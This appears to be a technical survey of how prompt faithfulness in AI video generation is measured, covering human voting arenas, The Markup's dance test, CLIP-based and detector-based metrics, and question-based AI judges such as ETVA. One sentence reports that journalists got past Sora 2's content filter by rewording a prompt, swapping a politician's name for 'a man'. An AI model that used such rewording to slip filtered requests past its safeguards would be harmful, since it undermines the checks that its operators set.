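Since Arena moved its video arena from the chat service Discord to the web, only the person who wrote a prompt may vote on the resulting clips. On Discord, other members could vote too, and Arena published a separate ranking based only on prompt authors' votes. It discontinued that ranking in March 2026 because every vote now comes from an author. Authors are in a good position to judge faithfulness because they know what they meant, such as whose left "to the left of a girl" refers to.

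Nobody controls how much the prompts in public votes ask for. Both generators will probably get "a dog runs" right, so votes on it depend on how the videos look. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, warns that the mix of easy and hard prompts can hide systematic weaknesses. Some prompts are unusable. When Arena examined its image arena in early 2026, it removed about 15% of prompts, including one that asked for a résumé in plain text. The ratings of strong generators then rose and those of weak ones fell, because votes on such prompts had been close to random.

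Artificial Analysis no longer counts visitors' votes towards its video rankings and relies instead on private evaluators whom it screens. About one comparison in five is a check with a widely agreed answer, and the company discards all votes from a session that fails these checks. It also writes its own prompts, 1,000 for clips with sound and 500 for silent ones, and spreads the comparisons evenly over ten types of use and ten capabilities.

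One of the capabilities, "Complex Composition", covers counting, spatial relations, matching attributes to objects, and the order of events, which is most of what the egg prompt requires. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking for a capability once it has enough votes. A capability ranking measures faithfulness better than the overall one, but only the prompts differ. Evaluators still choose the clip they prefer, though short hints beside each pair point them to what the prompt is meant to test.

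The company retires prompts when votes no longer separate the generators. This removes prompts that every generator handles well, but it might also remove some that they all fail in the same way.

### Asking about the prompt separately

A more direct approach is to ask raters separately about their overall preference and how well each clip followed its prompt. When Google introduced Veo 2 in December 2024, it had raters compare eight-second clips made from 1,003 prompts that Meta had published for testing video generators. The Decoder reported that Veo 2 beat its competitors, including OpenAI's Sora Turbo, on both measures. Google was testing its own product, but the agreement between the two results is consistent with other evidence.

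For the *GeneVA* dataset (2025), online participants watched each generated clip in full, marked its faults, and then rated its visual quality and its match with the prompt. Sora's clips scored higher than those of two other generators on both ratings. In the AIGVE-60K collection, ranking 30 generators by quality gave nearly the same order as ranking them by match with the prompt. A large lead in an arena is therefore probably a fair sign that a generator also follows prompts better than its rival on average, but a lead of 20 or 30 points is not, because a modest difference in looks could produce it.

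Raters can also judge criteria separately in larger evaluations. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* had 60 experts each judge about 50 text-to-video pairs and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each criterion, including fidelity to the request. Alibaba's AI Arena, which covers still images, has more than 200 evaluators and lists subject accuracy as a separate criterion. Arena and Artificial Analysis ask voters only for a preference.

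*VibeVideoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make videos by writing code, combined prompt match and overall quality in one question, asking voters which video "better matches the prompt and is better overall". Voters could also answer "both bad", but the researchers computed the ratings only from votes that picked a winner, so the ranking did not reflect how often voters judged both videos bad.

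In the same study, some agents delivered no video for some tasks. The human ranking missed these failures because people can't vote on a video that doesn't exist. When the researchers counted each missing video as zero in their automatic score, one of the nine systems fell from fourth place to seventh, and the rank correlation between the human and automatic rankings dropped from 0.98 to 0.77. A released generator that refuses a prompt benefits in the same way if the voting site leaves out that comparison.

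### The Markup's dance test

A different kind of test sets a specific task and checks whether any product can do it. *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes one such test, run in late 2025 by journalists at The Markup and CalMatters, two merged American newsrooms. They chose nine dances. Six were popular: the Macarena, the Mashed Potato, the chicken dance, the sprinkler, and the Apple and Renegade dances from TikTok. Two were traditional, the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians in California and a folklórico dance from Jalisco in Mexico. The ninth was an exercise from Lester Horton's modern-dance technique.

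The journalists submitted each prompt once to Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3, producing 36 clips. Each prompt described one dancer, a setting and a still camera. Sora 2's filters rejected three prompts until the journalists reworded them, in one case by replacing a politician with "a man" in a prompt about dancing the Macarena.

A reviewer then answered six yes/no questions about each clip, with help from a second reviewer when necessary:

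1. Does the main subject dance at all?
2. Does the subject perform the dance in the prompt?
3. Does the subject's appearance stay the same throughout?
4. Are the movements realistic for a human body?
5. Does the setting match the prompt?
6. Do the camera's angle and position match it?

Dancers who knew the traditions reviewed the clips of cultural dances. For the popular ones, the journalists compared the clips with videos on YouTube.

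None of the 36 clips showed the dance the prompt asked for, though 35 showed somebody dancing. The other, from Kling 2.5, showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. Eleven of the 36 had faults in movement or appearance, such as limbs that melted and re-formed.

The choreographer Emma Andre called Veo 3.1's version of the Horton exercise "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not show the requested movement. In the companion article, The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), the folklórico teacher Nadia Arambula found none of the footwork, posture or skirt movement that define the Jalisco style. She said she had to pause the clips to notice some visual flaws and might have missed them while scrolling.

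In an arena, the four products' clips of each dance would have formed six pairs, and voters would have picked a winner in most of them, probably the smoothest dancer. The ratings would have ranked the four products on a task at which all four scored zero. Most voters would also not have known what the Horton exercise looks like, so a convincing dancer would have seemed to satisfy the prompt. Judging whether a clip shows a named action takes someone who knows the action or a reference video to compare with.

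The journalists found that prompts describing the steps in detail did not produce more accurate dances than simple prompts did, which suggests that the generators' failures weren't only due to missing the link between a dance's name and its steps. The sprinkler prompt, for example, specified one hand behind the neck and the other sweeping in a wide arc. Such prompts may still have been too vague, and the journalists had ChatGPT edit all the prompts to suit Sora 2's guidelines, which may have put the other three products at a disadvantage.

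Zero out of 36 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the clips cover only nine dances. If the generators could perform a quarter of all dances, they would still fail all nine in a random sample about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), and these nine were not chosen at random. One attempt per product can't show whether a user who tried ten times would get a usable clip. The yes/no question gave no credit for a Macarena with half the right arm movements, so the results don't distinguish near misses from clips that look nothing like the dance. They are little evidence of how well the generators handle ordinary actions such as stirring with a fork, which involve no fixed series of steps.

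Similar tests by the same journalists in late 2024 had produced more impossible limb movements, and several newer generators now rank above all four products on Arena. Voters would be expected to choose a clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash over one from Veo 3.1 nearly three times in four, but that preference rate doesn't measure whether the newer generator can show the Macarena correctly.

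## Scores built from embeddings, captions and object detectors

The Markup needed several people to check 36 clips, while an automatic metric can score thousands without anyone watching them. The older metrics use embeddings (lists of numbers), written captions or object detectors, and each method can check only some parts of a prompt.

### CLIPScore, step by step

CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training moved the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart, so the embedding of a photograph of a bicycle against a wall ends up close to that of the words "a bicycle against a wall".

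*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used this closeness to grade captions that software had written for photographs. Video researchers instead hold the text fixed and grade the pictures.

1. The text network turns the prompt into an embedding p. In the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues chose, p has 512 numbers.
2. The program takes T frames from the clip and shrinks each one to 224 by 224 pixels. The image network turns frame t into an embedding v_t, also of 512 numbers.
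3. The program computes the cosine between each v_t and p, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. It averages the cosines over all the frames.

In symbols,

S = (1/T) Σ cos(v_t, p), where cos(v, p) = (v · p) / (|v| |p|).

If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be 24/25, or 0.96. With real embeddings, Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and mostly saw values between 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores out. *EvalCrafter* (Liu, Cun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 700 prompts for video generators, averages the cosines without this scaling. A score of 0.75 in one paper may therefore mean the same as 0.30 in another.

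CLIPScore can check a single frame for objects, their more obvious attributes and the setting. Hessel and colleagues tested it on photographs with two captions, one correct and one with a wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Small details are harder to check. The network divides each shrunken frame into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. An egg 60 pixels wide in a frame 720 pixels high shrinks to about 19 pixels, less than one patch, which makes it hard to count three of them.

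The program also compares every frame with the whole prompt, including events that happen at other times. In a faithful clip of the egg prompt, the frames that show the stirring don't show the man cracking the egg or switching off the lamp. An almost static clip with the man, the girl, the eggs, a bowl, a fork and a lamp in every frame might score just as well.

### Why the average cannot detect order

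A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If π is any reordering of the frames, then

(1/T) Σ cos(v_π(t), p) = (1/T) Σ cos(v_t, p).

Suppose four frames from a clip of an egg breaking into a bowl have cosine similarities with the prompt of 0.24, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.28. The average is 0.28. Playing the clip backwards would show the egg reassembling and leaving the bowl, but the average would still be 0.28. A better image network would change the four numbers, but their average still wouldn't depend on the order of the frames.

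The scores are exactly equal only if the two clips contain the same frames in a different order. If a generator made a clip in which the lamp goes off first, the man would crack the egg in the dark. The score would probably change, but the reason would be the darker frames, not the wrong order of events.

For FETV, Liu and colleagues used a variant that averages the embeddings of 16 frames and then takes a single cosine. An average of embeddings doesn't depend on order either. The two versions do differ in another way. If every frame's embedding has length 1 and v̄ is their average, then

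cos(v̄, p) = S / |v̄|.

The length of v̄ is 1 when all the frames are identical and falls as they vary more. The variant therefore raises the scores of clips in which a lot changes, whether or not the prompt describes change.

### Video encoders

A video encoder takes several frames at once and returns one embedding for the clip, so it could in principle distinguish a clip from its reverse. ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, was trained on clips from InternVid. *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) reports that InternVid contains 234 million clips from more than 7 million web videos, with software-written descriptions. The score is again a cosine, between the video's embedding and the prompt's.

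*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 16 separate scores, uses ViCLIP to measure how well a clip matches its prompt overall. Three of the four generators tested scored 25.2, 25.7 and 26.4 out of 100, and the fourth scored 7.7. The metric separated a very weak generator from the rest but gave the other three similar scores.

*Multimodal Contextualized Support for Enhancing Video Retrieval System* (2024) notes that the ViCLIP models can encode only eight frames. Eight frames spread evenly over a 15-second clip are almost two seconds apart, long enough for a man to crack an egg between two of them.

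CLIP and ViCLIP turn the prompt and the frames into separate embeddings, and the score compares only those embeddings. Liu and colleagues introduced UMTScore with FETV. Its underlying model, UMT, has an additional network that takes in features of the video and the text together and estimates whether they match. This lets the model, at least in principle, relate the word "stirs" to a particular person in the frames. UMT was trained on 25 million captioned clips, four frames at a time, and then on a smaller collection with 12 frames per clip. In FETV's own tests, UMTScore agreed with human ratings more closely than CLIPScore did.

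A model that takes in several frames doesn't necessarily represent their order. During training, it has to match each clip with its own caption among many others. If that caption mentions an egg and the others are about football and volcanoes, one frame showing an egg is enough to find the match, so training does little to make the model sensitive to order.

Researchers test whether a model uses the order of frames by shuffling or reversing them and measuring how much worse the model gets at finding the right clip for a description. *SViTT* (2023) reports that Singularity, an earlier model that reads several frames, scored 66.6 with the frames in order and 66.3 with them shuffled. The paper attributes this small drop to Singularity summarising each frame separately and combining the summaries only at the end. The paper's own model, which compares frames earlier, fell from 69.3 to 65.8 when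 they were shuffled.

How much order matters also depends on the descriptions. *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* (2026) tested a CLIP-based video model on two versions of a collection of short clips of hand movements. The descriptions in one version leave out object names, as in "pushing something from left to right", and those in the other include them.

| Frames | Right clip first, objects not named | Right clip first, objects named |
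|---|---|---|
| In order | 78.7% | 48.1% |
| Shuffled | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| Reversed | 36.0% | 39.8% |

When the descriptions named the objects, the model kept more than four fifths of its accuracy on clips played backwards. Prompts for video generators nearly always name their objects, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to how such a model would behave as a metric. However, these results come from search models, and ViCLIP and UMTScore may be somewhat more or less sensitive to reversal.

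*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether an improved model has learned anything about order, by comparing its gain over the old model on normal clips with its gain on reversed clips. If the first gain is a + b and the second is a − b, where a has nothing to do with order and b depends on it, then the share of the normal-clip gain that comes from order is b/(a + b). The new model in *Static Content First, Dynamics on Top* gained 6.3 points on normal clips and 2.1 on reversed ones when the objects had no names, so b is 2.1 and a third of the gain came from order. When the objects had names, it gained 3.5 points on normal clips and lost 2.4 on reversed ones, so the share was 84%. Training can therefore teach some sensitivity to order, even though the standard method teaches little.

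Text encoders have a similar weakness with word order. *ICSVR* (2023) scrambled the words of the descriptions given to several video search models, and their accuracy fell by only about 5 to 9% on average. In *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), language models tended to place a sentence closest to one with the same words in a different order. "He cracks the egg and she stirs" and "she cracks the egg and he stirs" may thus have almost the same embedding, so a video might score about the same against either prompt, even with a perfect video encoder.

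Vision-language models vary in how sensitive they are to frame order. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling the frames lowered three recent models' accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), 38 of 41 comparisons between ordered and shuffled frames showed no clear difference. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling hardly affected how well such models recognised emotions, though it greatly reduced the accuracy of specialised video models.

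### Comparing a description with the prompt

Another approach is to have software describe the clip and then compare the description with the prompt. For the BLIP-BLEU score in EvalCrafter, a captioning model called BLIP2 writes five captions for each clip. A program compares each caption with the prompt using BLEU, a measure from machine translation, and averages the results:

S = (1/5) Σ BLEU(prompt, caption_k).

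BLEU measures what share of the words in one text, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in another. For the prompt "a man cracks one egg into a bowl", a faithful clip might get the caption "a guy breaks an egg over a dish". Three of the caption's eight words (both instances of "a", and "egg") are in the prompt, and none of its seven two-word runs are. A clip with the wrong person might get the caption "a woman cracks one egg into a bowl", which scores far higher because it shares seven of eight words and five of seven two-word runs. The standard form of BLEU multiplies the shares together, so the faithful clip would get zero unless the program adjusts for counts of zero.

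BLIP-CLIP, a related score, reduces this problem by comparing meaning instead of using BLEU. It takes the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the prompt, so "guy" and "man" count as similar. But neither score can recover what the caption left out. The captioning model doesn't receive the prompt, so nothing directs it to mention the number of eggs or the colour of the apron. "Two people cooking in a kitchen" is a good caption for the egg clip, but it omits nearly everything the prompt specified.

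*T2V-CompBench* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics on prompts that combine several objects or actions. It computed both caption scores for each frame and averaged them, which also removes the order of events. In principle, caption-based scores can check the main objects and the most obvious action, but they can check counts, colours and positions only if the caption includes them.

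### A separate tool for each kind of claim

In VBench, EvalCrafter and T2V-CompBench, each prompt tests one or a few kinds of claim, and a specialised tool checks each kind. The main tools are detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise, and classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list.

| Claim | VBench | EvalCrafter | T2V-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | GRiT, a detector that also writes captions | SAM-Track, which finds and follows objects | part of other scores |
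| Count | none | SAM-Track | GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts object names as text |
| Colour | GRiT's caption of the object | SAM-Track | LLaVA, a vision-language model |
| Left, right, above, below | GRiT's boxes | none | GroundingDINO's boxes |
| Action | UMT, choosing among 400 actions | VideoMAE V2, choosing among 400 actions | LLaVA |
| Direction of an object's motion | none | none | DOT, which tracks points across frames |

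Two metrics that check the same claim can score it differently. For counts, EvalCrafter scores each checked frame as 1 minus the relative error, so four eggs instead of three score 0.67. T2V-CompBench gives a frame 1 for an exact count and 0 otherwise. Both then average over frames, which works when the count should stay constant. With the prompt "Four pandas munch bamboo in the garden", a clip from the generator Open-Sora 1.2 scored 0.875, which corresponds to a correct count in 14 of 16 frames. But in the egg prompt, the man cracks one of the three eggs. If he does so halfway through, a faithful clip scores only 0.5 under T2V-CompBench's rule and 0.83 under EvalCrafter's.

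To check actions, VBench passes 16 frames to UMT, keeps up to five labels with scores above 0.85, and counts the clip as correct if the requested action is among them. The 400 labels come from Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions. The test can't cover actions outside this list, such as the Horton exercise from The Markup's test, and it doesn't check who performs the action. It was easy for the generators of 2023, four of which scored between 78% and 97%.

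The direction of motion is harder to measure because the camera may move too. If the camera follows a runner to the right, the runner stays in the middle of the picture while the background slides left. A program that compares the runner's position in the first and last frames would find no movement. T2V-CompBench tracks points on the runner and on the background, averages the motion of each set, and subtracts the background's motion from the runner's, which correctly gives movement to the right.

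T2V-CompBench also scores attributes that change, which is the closest any of the three comes to checking a sequence. For "Bright green leaf wilts to brown", the language model GPT-4 extracts the starting state ("bright green leaf") and the final one ("brown leaf"). LLaVA then scores each frame against both. The first frame should match the starting state, the last should match the final one, and the rest should fall in between, so a reversed clip would fail. This covers a change in one object but not the order of separate events such as cracking, stirring and switching off a lamp.

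In principle, the component approach can check objects, attributes, counts, spatial relations and listed actions, each with its own tool. None of the three benchmarks scores the order of events.

### From a cat and a fireplace to 0.8394

T2V-CompBench illustrates its spatial scoring with a video that Mochi generated from the prompt "A cat sitting on the left of a fireplace". The video scored 0.8394.

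1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and returns three items: the relation "left", the first object "cat" and the second object "fireplace".
2. The program takes 16 evenly spaced frames.
3. GroundingDINO looks for a cat and a fireplace in each frame and draws boxes around them. The program removes duplicate boxes. If several pairs remain, it picks the most probable.
4. The program finds the centres of the two boxes, (x₁, y₁) for the cat and (x₂, y₂) for the fireplace. The cat counts as being on the left if x₁ < x₂ and |x₁ − x₂| > |y₁ − y₂|, meaning that the boxes are further apart sideways than vertically.
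5. If the test fails, the frame scores 0. If it succeeds, the frame scores 1 − IoU. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.
6. The clip's score is the average over the 16 frames.

In an invented example frame, the cat's box is 120 pixels square with its centre at (120, 240), and the fireplace's box is 240 pixels square with its centre at (280, 180). The centres are 160 pixels apart horizontally and 60 vertically, so the frame passes the test. The boxes overlap in a strip of 20 by 120 pixels, which is 2,400 of the 69,600 pixels they cover together. The IoU is therefore 0.034, and the frame scores 0.97.

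The final average doesn't show what went wrong. A score of 0.8394 could mean that the cat was on the left in all 16 frames and its box overlapped the fireplace's by 16% on average. It could also mean that the overlap was only about 4% and the test failed in two frames, perhaps because the detector missed the cat. Mochi's clip for the opposite prompt, with the cat on the right, scored 0.9706. The test must have succeeded in every frame of that clip, because one failure would have limited the score to 15/16, or 0.9375.

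Sun and colleagues also report the parts of the spatial score separately. LVD, which uses a language model to plan the layout of a scene, produced both objects in 63% of its clips and placed them correctly in 90% of those. Kling 1.0 produced both objects in 90% of its clips and placed them correctly in 57% of those. Roughly 57% of LVD's clips and 51% of Kling's were therefore correct, but most of LVD's failures came from missing objects, while Kling usually put them in the wrong place.

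The rule uses the picture's left and right, not the girl's. It also doesn't check whether the cat is sitting, so a cat that stands, sleeps or runs on the spot gets the same score.

### Cut-offs, missed objects and convenient prompts

Fixed cut-offs can turn a tiny difference between clips into a large one in their scores. If the invented cat moves right until its centre is 61 pixels from the fireplace's horizontally and 60 vertically, the frame scores 0.75. Moving the cat two more pixels drops the score to 0, although no viewer would notice the change. EvalCrafter classes a clip's motion as large if the average movement between frames exceeds 5, a value that Liu and colleagues chose by eye. In *Video Generation Evaluation*, slides from a 2026 student project, Liao lists among the limitations of current benchmarks that clips with similar motion can get opposite yes/no results.

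Detectors also miss things that people see easily. VBench tests the setting by having the Tag2Text model caption each frame, then checking that the caption contains every word of the requested scene. Liao shows a clip made for the prompt "art gallery" that scores 0 although the gallery is plainly visible, because Tag2Text's captions omitted the label. Someone who sees only the score can't tell this error from a failure by the generator. If a detector misses objects equally often in every generator's clips, the ranking of generators may not change, but a generator with an unusual visual style could score lower for its style alone.

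Benchmark designers reduce these errors by choosing prompts that their tools can handle. VBench's prompts for object tests come from COCO, a standard dataset with 80 object classes. VBench excludes "mouse" because it could mean the animal or the device, and leaves skateboards and surfboards out of the colour test because detectors might confuse them. T2V-CompBench uses nouns for things that fit in a bounding box, such as "car" and "dog", and avoids nouns such as "sky".

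These choices make the scores more reliable on the benchmark's own prompts but less informative about other prompts. COCO includes bowls and forks but not eggs, aprons or lamps, so VBench's object prompts would leave out half the props in the egg scene. T2V-CompBench's prompts average about 10 words and reach at most 23, while the egg prompt has 42. T2V-CompBench is also intended for clips of two to five seconds and warns that a fixed number of frames may be too few for longer ones.

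Testing colour and position in separate prompts can also miss failures to combine them. VBench has around 100 prompts for each of its scores, so a generator's colour score and its spatial score mostly come from different clips. A generator could do well on both and still fail whenever one prompt specifies both a colour and a position, such as a red apron on the left.

Some scores also leave out clips that failed an earlier check. VBench's colour score counts only clips in which the detector found the object, so a clip that should show a red apron doesn't lower the score if it has no apron. The generator CogVideo scored 79.6% on colour, slightly above VideoCrafter's 78.8%, but it scored 73% on whether the object appears at all, against VideoCrafter's 87%.

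### Uses in 2026

CLIPScore's main advantage is speed. On one consumer graphics card in 2021, Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 pairs of images and captions a minute. At 16 frames per clip, that would be 250 clips a minute, while Zeng and colleagues' checklist evaluator takes two minutes per clip. CLIPScore is therefore still reasonable for a rough first pass over a very large collection, such as discarding clips that have nothing to do with their text. It is also still used for its original purpose, as in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which includes it among the measures for software that describes traffic scenes.

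Video encoders are also used to search video collections by text. The 2026 work on multi-view captions used 10 million InternVid clips for training, and the two papers that reversed clips to test sensitivity to order appeared in November 2026. Improvements in encoders for search could carry over to scores like ViCLIP's, which use the same calculation.

Liao audited four benchmarks, including VBench and EvalCrafter, to see whether such scores can show that a faster method of generating video has preserved its quality. This use is comparatively safe because the two sets of clips come from closely related generators, so a detector's blind spots probably affect both in much the same way. Comparing unrelated generators is riskier because the blind spots may affect each one differently.

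T2V-CompBench had already moved partly away from specialised tools in 2024, taking four of its seven scores from the vision-language model LLaVA. Sun and colleagues list the lack of a single metric for all seven categories as a limitation that better vision-language models might remove.

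## Scores built from questions and AI judges

A vision-language model can answer questions about objects, colours, positions and actions alike, so one model can in principle do the work of a whole set of detectors and classifiers. The question method turns its answers into a score. A language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions, a vision-language model answers each of them from frames of the clip, and a program takes the share of answers that are "yes":

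S = (1/n) Σ aᵢ,

where n is the number of questions and aᵢ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

For the egg prompt, the questions might include "Is the man's apron red?", "Does the man crack an egg?" and "Does the girl stir with a fork?" A clip that passes 10 of 12 such questions scores 0.83. A developer can also see from the individual answers which requirements the clip missed, but can't tell that from a cosine of 0.28.

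Every question counts the same, whether it is about the colour of the apron or the event that ends the scene. One mistake can also lower the score several times. If the girl is missing, the clip fails the questions about her presence, her position and her stirring.

### Origins in image evaluation

Hu, Liu and colleagues developed the method for still images in *TIFA* (2023). The language model GPT-3 wrote questions about a prompt's colours, shapes and other properties, and a separate model answered them from the picture. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2024), Cho, Hu and colleagues limited each question to a single fact and recorded which facts depend on others. Asking whether an apron is a particular colour makes no sense if nobody is wearing one, but a model may still answer "yes".

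For T2VScore-A, an early version for video, Wu and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 three hand-written examples and had it write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. The score is the share of questions that a vision-language model gets right. Because the models of the time handled motion poorly, the researchers also ran CoTracker, which follows points from frame to frame, and gave the model the resulting tracks along with the clip. The tracks let models recognise camera movements they otherwise struggled with, such as a pan from right to left.

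The score depended heavily on which model answered the questions. Its rank correlation with human ratings of the TVGE clips was 0.18 with Otter, 0.29 with Video-LLaMA, 0.39 with the video version of mPLUG-OWL2 and 0.49 with GPT-4V. CLIPScore, which compares embeddings instead of asking questions, reached 0.34 on the same clips, higher than the score did with Otter or Video-LLaMA. All of these models are now several generations old.

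### How ETVA writes its questions

According to *ETVA* (Guan, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a language model asked to write questions about a prompt tends to pack too much into each one. In their example, a single question asks both whether water is pouring from a glass cup and whether the scene is a space station, so a "no" could refer to either part. ETVA instead divides the work into three steps, all of which use the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

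1. An extractor lists the prompt's entities (objects, people and places), their attributes and the relations between them. It also notes the background and any instruction about the camera.
2. A graph builder attaches each attribute to its entity and connects entities through their relations. The result is a scene graph, a network with the entities as its main nodes.
3. A traverser goes through the graph and writes a yes/no question for each node. It starts with the entities and continues with their attributes. It asks about a relation only after it has covered both of the entities involved.

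The paper's main example is a prompt for a clip of water pouring slowly from a glass cup in a space station. The extractor finds three entities (water, cup, space station), two attributes (the cup is glass, the water is transparent) and two relations (the water pours from the cup, and one thing is contained in another). It lists the water as transparent even though ETVA's instructions forbid adding attributes that the prompt doesn't mention. A clip with tinted water could therefore lose a point for something the prompt didn't ask for.

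In the published formula, each answer depends only on the question, some background knowledge and the clip, not on earlier answers. For example, a "no" to whether the clip shows a cup doesn't cancel the question about what the cup is made of.

### Background knowledge and staged reasoning

ETVA then has Qwen2.5-72B write down what the prompt implies but doesn't state. For the space station, it writes that liquids in weightlessness form floating spheres instead of falling streams and that water tends to stick together. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B receives these notes with the clip. For each question, it describes what the frames show, compares this with the question and the notes, and answers "yes" or "no".

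In *ETVA*, Guan and colleagues write that the model describes the frames without any text input, so the prompt can't influence what it reports. But the instruction printed in the supplement puts the prompt, the notes and the question in the same message as the clip. In the first stage, the model must check whether the clip shows what the text leads a viewer to expect. A model that has just read about a glass cup may be more likely to report one.

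The supplement also shows that the instruction for writing background notes contains two sample prompts. One asks for a cup of water to be poured out in a space station, and the answer about floating droplets is already filled in, so the space-station example can't show whether the language model would have recalled the physics without help. One of the sample notes also wrongly describes the droplets as free of air resistance, when the cabin of a space station is full of air.

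### Eight questions about a cup of water

The supplement gives the scores of ten generators' clips for this prompt. All ten ETVA scores are multiples of one eighth, so ETVA evidently used eight questions for the prompt. VideoScore is a model trained on human ratings, and the other two older scores are the caption and embedding scores from the previous section. Four of the clips scored as follows.

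| Generator | BLIP-BLEU | CLIPScore | VideoScore | ETVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.081 | 0.374 | 1.690 | 8 of 8 |
| Vidu 1.5 | 0.264 | 0.387 | 2.110 | 6 of 8 |
| Kling 1.5 | 0.163 | 0.384 | 1.960 | 3 of 8 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0.264 | 0.318 | 2.271 | 2 of 8 |

Sora's clip showed the water behaving as it would in weightlessness and Kling's did not, but Kling's clip scored higher on all three older metrics. Sora's came last of the ten on both BLIP-BLEU and VideoScore. On CLIPScore it came third, 0.01 behind Kling's, a gap too small to mean much.

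This example may not be about faithfulness. The prompt asks for water pouring in a space station, where water doesn't pour. A clip with an ordinary falling stream matches the words but gets the physics wrong, so ETVA's score mixes faithfulness with physical accuracy, which other researchers keep separate. Kling's clip also failed five questions, not just one about weightlessness. Either it lacked other things too, or the notes on physics influenced the answers to questions about something else.

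Scores that count answers are also coarse. For the prompt "A leaf turns from green to red", the ten clips received only three different scores. Two got full marks, three got one half and five got one quarter. ETVA can't rank those last five clips against one another, even if viewers would. Giving every question equal weight can also make an obvious error look small. When the prompt asked for three owls and Sora produced four, the clip still scored about 88 out of 100.

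### What each part of ETVA adds

Guan and colleagues had five people answer ETVA's questions about 1,575 clips and took the majority answer as correct. They then switched off parts of the method and measured how often the remaining program gave the same answer as the people.

| How Qwen2-VL answers | Answers that match people's |
|---|---|
| Directly | 63.1% |
| With background notes only | 65.5% |
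| With staged reasoning only | 67.3% |
| With notes and reasoning, but no description of the frames | 82.7% |
| Full method | 89.3% |

The notes alone add about 2 points and the staged reasoning alone adds about 4, but together they add 26. Guan and colleagues argue that the notes reduce hallucination (reporting things that aren't in the clip) and that the model needs the reasoning stages to use the notes.

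Prompts about physical effects make up only 160 of the 2,000 in the full benchmark, and the 105 prompts in this test have a similar mix of question types. If the notes helped only with physics, leaving them out could not cause a 22-point drop. They must also affect the answers to ordinary questions, presumably because they describe what a correct video would look like. That description could help the model notice relevant details, or it could bias the model's answers towards what the notes describe, although the higher agreement with people favours the first explanation.

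Direct answers, at 63% accuracy, may have done no better than a program that always answered "yes". ETVA's average score across the 15 generators was about 0.64, so it answered "yes" to roughly 64% of the questions. It got about 11% of the questions wrong, so the correct answer was probably "yes" for between 53% and 75% of them, and a program that always answered "yes" would be right equally often.

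The scene graph also helps ETVA's scores agree better with people's. When Guan and colleagues skipped it and had the language model write questions directly from the prompt, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

### One question for the whole prompt

An AI judge can also assess the whole prompt at once. The simplest form asks "Does this video show…?", followed by the prompt, and records how strongly the model leans towards "yes". A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it first computes the probability of every possible choice. The score is the probability it gives to "yes" as the first token of the answer:

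S = P("yes" | clip, question).

VQAScore, a metric from 2024, made it popular to score images by the probability that a model answers "yes". If the model would answer "yes" for two clips, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.62, this score ranks the first clip higher, while counting answers would give a tie. However, you can't tell from a low probability what caused it. The model may give 0.62 because the lamp stays on, because the picture is too dark to see the fork, or because the prompt is long. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for commercial models.

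One way to combine the two methods is to multiply the probabilities for several small questions. If the model gives 0.95 to each of nine requirements of the egg prompt and 0.1 to the tenth, the average is 0.87 but the product is only 0.06, so a single failure lowers the score much more. The product also falls as the list gets longer. Ten probabilities of 0.95 multiply to 0.60, so products are comparable only between clips of the same prompt.

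Another option is to ask the judge for a grade, as *Video-Bench* (2025) does with GPT-4o. The paper reports that a judge given only a written scale for visual quality often gives every clip the same middling grade. Video-Bench therefore shows the judge several clips from the same prompt together, so that each serves as a reference for the others.

Video-Bench scores faithfulness to the prompt through a conversation between two models. GPT-4o describes the clip. GPT-4o-mini, which handles only text, reads the description and the prompt and writes questions about details that the description may have missed. In an example about a koala among waves, it asks whether the animal's brown ever gets confused with the colour of the water. GPT-4o looks at the clip again, answers the questions, and gives a grade from 1 to 3 for objects, actions, colours or scenes, or from 1 to 5 for the prompt as a whole.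 Because the questions depend on the description, two clips of the same prompt may get different questions, and a clip whose first description was thorough could get easier ones.

The judge can also see two clips and choose the one that follows the prompt better, as human raters do in a pairwise comparison. This removes the need for a scale but introduces other errors. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, list earlier findings that multimodal judges favour answers because of their position and that their scores are unstable. The usual safeguard is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the clips. A judge that always picks the first clip will then choose a different clip each time.

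### Rubrics with a tool for each criterion

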